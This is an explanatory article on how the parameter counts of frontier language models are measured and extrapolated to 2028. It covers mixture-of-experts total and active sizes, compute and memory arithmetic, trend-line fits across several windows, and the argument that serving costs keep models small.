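# Projected parameter counts of frontier AI models, 2025 to 2028, and how they are extrapolated

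## What a parameter count measures in a mixture-of-experts model

Forecasts of the size of the largest language models in 2028 range from a few trillion parameters to a few hundred trillion. Near the low end, Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would outperform 100-trillion-parameter models at most customers' budgets. The high estimates are based on the memory of the hardware that chip makers plan to sell.

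A parameter is one learned number, or weight, in a neural network. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers that multiply it by large tables of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. Most leading developers no longer publish how many weights their best models have, so outsiders must estimate the number.

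Almost all current language models are Transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention lets each token draw on the text before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the parameter count of a standard Transformer as 12 × layers × width², where width is the number of values that represent each token. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters. Attention accounts for 4 of the 12 in the formula and the feed-forward network for 8, so two thirds of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks, the part that a mixture-of-experts design changes.

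### How a router picks experts

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released with its weights in December 2024, is a well-documented example. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 61 layers, and all but the first three are MoE layers. Each MoE layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. The router gives each routed expert a score between 0 and 1 by comparing the token's current vector with a reference vector for that expert, then selects the eight experts with the highest scores. The layer adds the outputs of these eight, weighted by their scores, to the output of the shared expert.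 Each MoE layer has its own router, so a token passes through 58 routers before the model makes a prediction.

Training shapes the experts and the router together, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router may select the same few experts too often, and *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on generation speed, warns that much of the model then goes unused, although its parameter count stays the same. DeepSeek's main remedy is an offset that the router adds to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the offset goes down for overloaded experts and up for underloaded ones.

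The number of experts alone is a poor guide to a model's size. If a designer splits every expert into four and activates four times as many, the weights and the work per token stay the same, but the router has more combinations to choose from. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives this as the reason for DeepSeek's small experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the basic scheme of routed and shared experts, but it changes the scoring formula and also turns the first few layers into MoE layers, where a fixed rule picks experts based on the token's identity.

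### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two parameter counts. The total count includes all its weights, while the active count includes only the weights used to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671B total parameters and 37B active parameters.

The published dimensions show that the gap comes from the experts each token doesn't use. Each expert consists of three weight matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million weights. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts hold about 656B weights, nearly the whole model. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or 23B weights across the 58 layers. The other 14B or so (attention, the three dense layers, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back) count in full towards both sizes.

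Total parameters divided by active parameters gives the sparsity factor, which is 18x for DeepSeek-V3. This is lower than the 32x ratio of total to active experts (256 to 8) because attention and the shared expert are always active. Mixtral-8x7B, from the French developer Mistral, has 46.7B total and 13B active parameters according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), so its sparsity factor is 3.6x, despite the "8x" in its name. Some sources instead give sparsity as the active share, which is 12.5% for an 8x model. *Assembly of Experts* does this when it describes DeepSeek-V3 as using about one eighteenth of its weights. Below, sparsity means the ratio of total to active parameters, so a higher number means a sparser model.

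Total and active parameter counts can grow at different rates. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V2 had 236B total and 21B active parameters. From V2 to V3, the total count grew by a factor of 2.8 and the active count by a factor of 1.8. A projection is hard to use if it is unclear which count it extends. Including dense models from before the switch to MoE adds to the confusion, because their total and active counts are equal.

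### Active parameters set the computation

Running one token through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token, a rule that comes from Kaplan and colleagues and that *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scaling research, still derives in the same way:

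C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is the pretraining compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For an MoE model, N has to be the active count, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses to estimate training emissions. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵, 18 times too much.

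The rule is approximate. It gives 222 billion operations per training token for DeepSeek-V3, while Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the text before it, which grows with the length of the text and must account for part of the difference. *Hugging Carbon* uses a factor of 5 to 8, depending on the architecture. Errors of this size hardly matter when forecasts differ a hundredfold.

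Compute alone does not fix a model's size, since the same budget can pay for a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A model is compute-optimal when its size and its number of training tokens give the lowest prediction error, or loss, for a fixed amount of pretraining compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for that balance by training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods fitted the loss to a formula:

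L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, the second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too few tokens. The two exponents are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, loss is lowest where the two penalties match. The ratio of tokens to parameters is then (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that an exponent of 0.35 and a B of 2.85 times A give the familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter.

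Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280B parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70B parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The finding also implied that model size should grow more slowly with compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a 5.5 times larger model for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' equal split makes it about 3.2 times larger. For a thousandfold increase, the model would be about 170 times larger under the first rule and about 32 times larger under the second.

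With a tokens-per-parameter ratio r, the 6-times rule turns around into a formula for size:

active parameters = √(C / 6r), and total parameters = sparsity factor × active parameters

A projection from compute therefore needs a forecast of C, a value for r and a value for the sparsity factor. Only the first is a hardware forecast. The value of 20 for r comes from dense models and ignores the cost of running the model. Developers often deliberately go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to serve, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls overtraining. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. It is unclear how much of that is overtraining, because the best ratio is higher for an MoE model than for a dense one.

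### Total parameters set the memory

All of a model's weights must be in memory before it can respond, regardless of which experts a token uses. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each and about 336 GB at 4 bits. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, is a useful comparison. The computation and cache figures come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other figures are simple calculations.

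| | DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | Llama 3.1 405B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671B | 405B |
| Active parameters | 37B | 405B |
| Sparsity factor | 18x | 1x |
| Weights at 8 bits | 671 GB | 405 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 336 GB | 203 GB |
| Training computation per token | 250 billion operations | 2,448 billion operations |
| KV cache per token of text | 70 KB | 516 KB |

DeepSeek-V3 needs two thirds more memory for its weights than the Llama model but about a tenth of the computation. Adding experts increases the memory needed without changing the number of operations. Brown University's *Efficient Mixture of Experts Models* makes this point about a single layer.

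The weights are kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI chip. It has to be fast because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read the weights again at each step. Serving (running a trained model for users) becomes cheaper when the chips handle many requests in one batch, because they can then read the weights once for the whole batch. In an MoE model, though, different tokens use different experts. If a router like DeepSeek-V3's spread its choices evenly, a batch of 128 tokens would use about 98% of the routed experts in every layer. A single token needs 37B parameters, but a busy service reads almost all 671B at every step, so keeping the inactive weights in slower storage would delay every request. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that memory access, not computation, is the bottleneck at this stage.

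HBM also has to hold the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the text that a model has already read in a request. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3 on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of HBM, for a total of 1,128 GB. At 8 bits each, the weights leave about 457 GB for the cache. A request with 128,000 tokens of text fills 9 GB of cache, so roughly 50 such requests fit at once, or nearly 90 if the weights are reduced to 4 bits. If the cache were as large as Llama's, only about seven requests would fit alongside the 8-bit weights. DeepSeek's cache is small because of a compression method in its attention layers, not because of the experts.

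A model of several trillion parameters does not fit in such a server, so the speed of the links between chips begins to matter. A scale-up system is a group of chips linked so fast that they can serve one model almost as a single machine. In DeepSeek's servers, that group is eight chips, with links about four times as fast as the network between servers. When experts are on different chips, every token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this traffic alone would cap DeepSeek-V3 at 67 tokens per second over an ordinary data-centre network, and at about 1,200 over the links of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips. They call the second figure purely theoretical, and the first is also an idealised ceiling.

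A model can run even if it is too large for one scale-up system, and the main drawback is lower speed. DeepSeek, for example, generates answers on at least 320 chips in 40 servers, with one expert on each chip, although the network between servers is slower than the connections within them.

The cost of serving an MoE model therefore depends on both its total and active parameter counts. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Erdil's essay, concludes that an MoE model is cheaper to serve than a dense model with the same total count but more expensive than one with the same active count. This makes it hard to infer a closed model's size from its price, because many combinations of total and active parameters are compatible with the same price.

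### Which model counts as the frontier

"Frontier model" can mean the largest model anyone has trained, the largest on sale, or the most capable, and these are not always the same model. In December 2024, Erdil estimated from speeds and prices that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200B parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400B, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released in March 2023. If he was right, the most capable models of the day were between four and nine times smaller than GPT-4, which was older and weaker. He also thought both companies had probably trained larger models and used them to teach the smaller ones they sold.

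A developer may also finish training a model before it can offer it widely. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and model sizes on the forum LessWrong, imagines xAI and OpenAI each having a trained model of about 6 trillion parameters in January 2026. xAI would have enough 72-chip systems to serve all its users, while OpenAI would have to ration access or raise prices. OpenAI's largest widely available model would then be smaller than xAI's, even though both companies had trained models of the same size.

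A projection has to specify whether it covers all models or only those that companies sell, because the reasons for expecting growth or restraint do not apply equally to both. Training compute limits the size of any model. The cost of serving users and the memory of scale-up systems mainly limit models that are sold, so a developer with a strong enough reason could train a much larger model and keep it in-house.

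## Extending the historical trend

The most direct way to project model sizes for 2028 is to measure how fast they have grown and assume that rate will continue. This requires only the dates and sizes of past models, not a theory of why developers choose particular sizes. The result depends heavily on which models are included, because sizes since 2018 have grown very fast, then fallen, then recovered.

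### The record of disclosed sizes

The table covers well-known large language models from 2018 to autumn 2026. A dash marks a model without a reliable active count.

| Model | Date | Total | Active | Sparsity factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117M | 117M | 1x |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 175B | 175B | 1x |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6T | – | – |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540B | 540B | 1x |
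| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1.8T (rumoured) | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236B | 21B | 11x |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405B | 405B | 1x |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671B | 37B | 18x |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400B | 17B | 24x |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04T | 32.6B | 32x |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744B | 40B | 19x |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | 33x |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | 27x |
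| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688B | 33B | 21x |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816B | 42B | 19x |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05T | 49B | 21x |

The GPT sizes are the ones Erdil uses. OpenAI has never confirmed the figure for GPT-4, so any trend line through it relies on a rumour. The recent figures are more reliable because anyone can download most of these models and count the weights. Small differences between sources come from rounding. The developer's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, while *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 1.04 trillion and 32.6 billion. The date for DeepSeek V4-Pro is that of its preview, which Serious Insights (2026) puts at 24 April.

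Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, is the largest model in the table. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). Two other Chinese developers were close behind that month. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights (Xinhua, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). MiniMax was building a model with 2.7 trillion parameters (Constantin, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, 2026).

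The largest parameter count did not grow further in the autumn. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (刘, 2026) describes it as a 3-trillion-class model and still the largest open one. It is K3 with more post-training. The count remains 2.8 trillion total and about 104 billion active, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, so a forecaster who used the 3 trillion in the headline would record growth that did not happen.

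Other developers released much smaller models in the same weeks. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and that Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model from a US company. Mistral's Large 4 has slightly more than the 1 trillion parameters given in the headline of Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Tencent went from under 300 billion parameters to 770 billion with Hy4, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). These developers are still making their models larger, but they are catching up with sizes that others reached in 2025.

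### How total size, active size and sparsity moved

Total parameter count rose about 1,500-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Mixture-of-experts models then became larger than dense ones. GShard, a Google translation model from 2020, had over 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3, and Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion half a year after GPT-3. After GPT-4, the largest disclosed sizes were far lower, but they rose again from 405 billion in mid-2024 to 2.8 trillion two years later. Kimi K3 is the only model in the table with more parameters than GPT-4 is rumoured to have.

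Unlike total size, active size peaked with the large dense models, at 540 billion parameters for PaLM, and dropped to 37 billion with DeepSeek-V3. It has since risen to 104 billion in Kimi K3, still well below GPT-3's 175 billion. Kimi K3 is the largest open-weight model of 2026, but by the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter, it does less arithmetic per token than GPT-3, a 2020 model with one sixteenth as many weights.

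Rising sparsity accounts for the gap. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean model A.X K2 has 256 routed experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, while the active parameter count stayed at 33 billion. Each expert has the same dimensions as one in DeepSeek-V3, about 44 million weights, so the 64 extra experts add about 2.8 billion weights per layer and roughly 170 billion across the model. The only added computation per token is the router's scoring of the extra experts.

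Sparsity, measured as the ratio of total to active parameters, rose from 11x to 18x to about 32x between DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2, stayed there with V4-Pro, and then fell to 27x with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, nevertheless advertises higher sparsity, because Moonshot counts experts. K3 activates 16 of 896 experts, or one in 56, while K2 activated one in 48. If the experts within each model are equal in size, the two sets of figures imply that the parameters every token uses (attention, shared experts and so on) grew from about 11 billion in K2 to about 55 billion in K3. They grew faster than the model as a whole, which lowered the ratio of total to active parameters.

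Kimi K3 also shows how quickly an extrapolation can go wrong. In April 2026, Digital Applied's *MoE Architecture in 2026* described the fall since 2024 in the share of parameters that are active as a straight trend, and projected that frontier models in 2027 would have 5 trillion parameters with about 1% active. This is a vendor's blog post and a weak source for anything but published figures. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latest model on that trend, had 3.1% of its parameters active. Kimi K3, released three months later, had 3.7%.

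### Fitting a line to the logarithm

Model sizes grow by multiplication, so on an ordinary chart the latest models dwarf everything before them. Forecasters plot the logarithm of size against the date instead. Growth at a constant percentage then becomes a straight line:

log₁₀(size) = a + b × date

Here a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The growth factor per year is 10^b, and the doubling time in years is 0.301/b. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models in all three forms, as 5x a year, 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and one doubling every 5.2 months.

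Two models are enough to draw a line, and b is then the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes, divided by the number of years between them. With more models, the usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The forecaster needs to measure these distances in logarithms, because if an exponential curve is fitted to the raw sizes, a 10% miss on a 2-trillion-parameter model counts for far more than a tenfold miss on a 1-billion-parameter model, and the few largest models mostly determine the curve.

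The forecaster extends the trend line to the target date, so any error in the slope compounds with each year projected. If the slope is too steep by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the projection is 1.8 times too large after 2.5 years and 3.8 times too large after 5.8 years.

### Three windows carried to the end of 2028

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the total parameter count rose 10.3-fold in two years and nine months, or 2.33x a year. If that rate held for the 5.8 years from March 2023 to the end of 2028, the count would grow about 136-fold, from GPT-4's 1.8 trillion to about 245 trillion. Over that long a period, even rounding the annual rate to 2.3x lowers the result to about 225 trillion.

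DeepSeek's own models give a more recent growth rate. V4-Pro is 2.4 times as large as V3, which came out 16 months earlier, so parameter counts grew about 1.9x a year. Another 2.7 years at that rate would multiply V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters by 5.8, to about 9 trillion.

The slowest growth rate comes from the market-research firm Omdia. Its spring 2026 report on model trends found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up*. At that rate, parameter counts would reach 1.8 trillion at the end of 2028 if projected from V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion, or 2.4 trillion if projected from GPT-4's 1.8 trillion in 2023.

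| Window | Growth per year | Doubling time | Size at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.3x | 10 months | about 245T |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | 1.9x | 13 months | about 9T |
| Omdia, since 2021 | 1.05x | 14 years | about 2T |

The three projections differ by more than a factor of 100, although all assume steady growth in the same quantity. The first two growth rates are fairly close, so most of the difference between 245 trillion and 9 trillion comes from the starting points. The higher projection starts from a 2023 model that was already larger than V4-Pro and compounds for more than twice as long.

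The table of disclosed sizes makes Omdia's figure plausible despite the fast growth since 2024. Switch Transformer had as many parameters in January 2021 as V4-Pro had in April 2026. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported Omdia's findings three days after the V4-Pro preview, so the findings predate Kimi K3. A line from Switch Transformer to K3 still rises by only 11% a year, and would reach about 3.6 trillion parameters at the end of 2028.

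Omdia's explanation of the slowdown is the weaker part of its report. Alexander Harrowell, the analyst quoted in the announcement, links the slowdown to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. He says developers now get better results by letting a model use tools that run on cheap ordinary processors, so they have less need to make the model itself larger. This may well be true of recent models, but agents became common only from about 2024, so they cannot explain why sizes grew slowly in the three years before that.

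### Choices that change the slope

Moving one end of a window by a few months can change the projection more than any argument about causes. If the DeepSeek window ends twelve weeks later, at Kimi K3 instead of V4-Pro, the growth rate rises from 1.9x to 2.5x a year and the projection triples to 27 trillion parameters. Starting the window at DeepSeek-V2 instead of V3 has almost as large an effect. The sizes below are all simple calculations from the table of disclosed sizes.

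| Line | Growth per year | Size at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | 1.9x | 9T |
| DeepSeek-V2 to V4-Pro | 2.6x | 22T |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3 | 2.5x | 27T |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 1.6x | 9T |
| Switch Transformer to Kimi K3 | 1.1x | 3.6T |
| Fit through DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 | 2.3x | 18T |
| Fit through all nine MoE models since DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5x | 2.8T |

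When growth pauses after a record, the projection also depends on which date the forecaster uses for the record size, and more than one choice is defensible. A trend line from DeepSeek-V3 to K3's announcement in July, at 2.8 trillion parameters, leads to 27 trillion. K3.1 Pro is the same size, and ending the line at its launch in October leads to only about 15 trillion.

The last two rows of the table show how the forecast depends on which models are included. A line through the four successively larger models since DeepSeek-V3 leads to 18 trillion parameters. A line through all nine MoE models in the same period leads to 2.8 trillion, the size that Kimi K3 had already reached in July 2026. The results differ because a fit through all models estimates the size of a typical release, while a fit through record-setters estimates the size of the largest. The record-setters are therefore the better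 basis for forecasting the largest model of 2028, but there are so few of them that a single outlier can tilt the line. With four points, the standard 95% prediction interval around 18 trillion runs from about 2 trillion to about 170 trillion. That interval accounts only for scatter around the trend and assumes that the trend will continue.

Fitting one trend to dense and MoE models together distorts the slope, and the distortion depends on whether the forecaster extends total or active parameters. From GPT-3 to Kimi K3, total size grew about 1.6x a year, while active size shrank about 8% a year. Part of the growth in total size therefore comes from the switch to MoE, in which extra weights add little computation, and the industry can make that switch only once. A comment under *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, a forum post about an early dataset of model sizes, adds that very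 large lookup tables for words or categories inflate a count in the same way, because any one input uses only a few of their parameters. Fitting dense and MoE models separately avoids this distortion, but neither series then covers the whole period, because the dense models in the table end with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and the MoE models with known active counts begin in the same year.

Forecasters also have only public parameter counts to work with. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Since 2024 the public record has consisted mostly of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, so a trend line fitted to it describes the developers of those models. The record was incomplete even before then. Many published trends use Epoch AI's dataset of notable models,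 and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that Epoch picks the entries by hand, for reasons such as record performance or a high citation count.

### Why forecasters use trend lines anyway

People who rely on trend lines know that the choice of window matters, but they argue that modeling each cause of growth separately is worse. The size of a future model depends on budgets, chip memory, training methods, the supply of text, competition and customers' patience with slow answers. Someone who models these separately has to get all of them and their interactions right, and will still leave out causes that nobody has thought of yet. Past growth already includes the net effect of everything that mattered, including the causes nobody listed. If many independent causes push in different directions, a change in one may have little effect on the total.

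Long records give this argument some support. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2021) compiled the sizes of 139 machine learning systems built between 1952 and 2021. It used parameter count because earlier work had linked it to performance and because developers usually published it or described their models well enough for an estimate. The second reason applies much less now. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022) used a larger dataset and found that language models grew steadily by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, or about 27% a year. This growth continued through several complete changes in hardware and method. Extending the trend from almost any point before 2018 would have produced a reasonably good forecast.

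The highest growth rate cited comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. In a keynote in January 2026, he said that models were growing tenfold every year, according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). He presented no data and did not say whether he meant parameters, although he later spoke of models being ten times larger. If parameter counts grew tenfold every year from Kimi K3, they would reach about 800 trillion by the end of 2028. No disclosed sizes since 2020 support such a rate over a period of a year or more. One of the largest recent increases was from Moonshot's K2 to K3, a factor of 2.7 in twelve months. Huang was introducing Nvidia's next generation of chips and used the claim to argue that customers need a new generation every year, so he had a commercial interest in a high number.

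### The break of 2023 and earlier ones

Erdil's main evidence against simple extrapolation is that the trend reversed after GPT-4. He notes that continued growth at the rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have led to models of close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024 (an exact extension gives about 8 trillion). The largest model in the table from that month is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, and Erdil thought the best closed models were smaller still. The extrapolation was too high by a factor of 12 after less than two years. He attributes the reversal largely to the cost of serving many more users, which nobody could have predicted from past model sizes alone in March 2023.

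Parameter counts had departed from earlier trends too. They grew about 39x a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and anyone who extended that rate to March 2023, when GPT-4 arrived, would have expected a model with about 4,000 trillion parameters. Before that, the steady growth since the 1950s had sped up sharply in 2018. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the slope on a logarithmic chart became ten times as large. They also found a tenfold jump in model size after 2020 that persisted two years later, when few models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters but many were larger or smaller.

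Because of the jump in parameter counts, growth from 2018 to 2022 can be described as either one trend or two separate ones. A single trend line has to span the jump, so it tends to be steeper than lines that treat the jump as a one-off. Even the total growth over the period is uncertain. The abstract of Epoch AI's *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* gives five orders of magnitude for language models, or about 18x a year, while the web version gives four, or 10x a year.

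Treating a break as a one-off change in level is also the best defence of trend lines after 2023. If the GPT-3 to GPT-4 line is extended past 2023 and compared with the largest open-weight models, it is too high every time, but by a similar factor:

| Date | Extended line | Open-weight model | Line divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 8T | DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 12 |
| July 2025 | 13T | Kimi K2, 1.04T | 12 |
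| April 2026 | 25T | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 1.6T | 16 |
| July 2026 | 31T | Kimi K3, 2.8T | 11 |

On this reading, model sizes dropped once by a factor of 11 to 16 and then went back to growing at roughly the old rate. Dividing the trend line by that factor lowers its projection for the end of 2028 from 245 trillion parameters to 15–22 trillion, close to the 18 trillion from the fit through the four recent records. The two estimates are not independent, because both rest on the same four models.

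The comparison also mixes developers. The old line runs through two OpenAI models, one of them with a rumoured size, while the new points are models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers that publish their weights. Part of the apparent drop may be a difference between these companies. If OpenAI's later models were larger than DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, the drop at OpenAI was smaller than twelvefold, or it has already ended.

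The drop could be read as a one-off only after it had happened. In March 2023, the same method would have projected 8 trillion parameters for the end of 2024, with no sign of a drop. Growth sped up in 2018, jumped after 2020 and reversed in 2023, three breaks in about five years. A projection made in late 2026 assumes there won't be another for a little over two years.

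## The view that serving costs will keep models small

The main argument against very large models starts from the drop in size after GPT-4. A developer pays once to train a model but pays to run it for every answer, so on a busy service, running the model can cost more than training it. A smaller model costs less to run, and training it on more text can make up for much of the lost quality.

Erdil set out this argument in December 2024, after estimating that GPT-4o (about 200B parameters) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 400B) were far smaller than GPT-4. Open-weight models gave firmer evidence, because their sizes are public. Mistral Large 2 (123B) and Llama 3.3 (70B) both scored higher overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expected something similar. In April 2023 he compared the race for more parameters to the race for higher processor clock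 speeds, which had reached a dead end, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

### Why models shrank after GPT-4

Erdil puts demand first among the causes. Until March 2023, developers chose the model size that reached a given capability with the least training compute. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought far more users than developers had probably expected, and running the models became a large part of the cost. That made overtraining attractive. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion. Training compute rose about tenfold, according to Epoch AI, while the parameter count stayed the same.

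Developers also used distillation, training a small model to match a larger one. In the simplest version, the small model trains on text the large one generates. More complex versions also use the large model's internal values and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled from larger models, as Erdil suspects, their small size is not evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped training large models.

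Another cause is the move from the Kaplan scaling law to the Chinchilla one, under which the best model for a given amount of compute is smaller and trained on more text. Overtraining also makes models smaller, but the Chinchilla law showed developers that their models were too large even without counting the cost of serving them. Open models changed quickly. In Epoch AI's table of training data, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, from the summer of 2022, have two to three training tokens per parameter, while LLaMA-65B and Falcon-180B, from 2023, have about 20. At a fixed training budget, going from 2 to 20 tokens per parameter cuts a model to about a third of its size.

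It is less clear how much of the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o this explains. Hoffmann and colleagues published their result a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. If OpenAI had already applied it to GPT-4, it would not explain why the models that followed were smaller.

Speed became more valuable when models began reasoning before they answered. Until then, a model was considered fast enough if it generated text as quickly as people read. Erdil considers a model that generates ten reasoning tokens for each token it shows the user, so a 500-token answer requires 5,500 tokens in all. At GPT-4 Turbo's 55 tokens per second, the user would wait 100 seconds for the full answer, compared with 37 to 55 seconds at GPT-4o's speed.

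Erdil's remaining cause is synthetic data, which is training text written by models. Normally, a developer with more compute uses a larger model, more text or both. With synthetic data, the extra compute can go into producing better text instead, so total training compute can grow while the ratio of tokens to parameters stays at the Chinchilla value. He compares this to AlphaGo, which generated its training games by playing against itself.

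### Which of these causes can act again

Erdil explicitly describes only the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling as a one-time effect. Once developers have corrected the ratio of parameters to training data, the optimal model size grows with compute again. He also thought that demand after GPT-4 probably jumped faster than serving costs would grow in the near future. Reasoning and synthetic data could still make some models smaller, because not every developer had fully adopted them, but he expected limits to what a very small model can do with good data.

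Erdil's view of demand now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and that the number of developers using OpenAI's coding assistant Codex each week rose to four million. Erdil was writing about spending, not tokens, so these reports do not refute him directly. But a shortage of serving capacity gives developers the same reason to prefer small models as the jump of 2023 did.

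### Choosing a size by lifetime cost

The effect of demand on the best size can be calculated. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fix the quality of a model, measured by its pretraining loss, and look for the cheapest way to train and serve it. Serving one token takes a third of the computation of training on one, so the quantity to minimise is:

lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

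N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and S is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime, counting both requests and answers. N and D must give the required loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. There is no general algebraic solution when S is above zero, so Sardana and colleagues find the best N and D numerically.

A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30B model could train one on 1.56 trillion tokens. (That is 52 tokens per parameter rather than 20, because the scaling law used here has slightly different exponents for parameters and training tokens.) If users will send and receive 5 trillion tokens, the 30B model takes 2.8 × 10²³ operations to train and 3.0 × 10²³ to serve, or 5.8 × 10²³ in total. A 16.4B model reaches the same loss with 3.27 trillion training tokens. It needs slightly more operations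 to train, at 3.2 × 10²³, but only 1.6 × 10²³ to serve, so the total is 16% lower.

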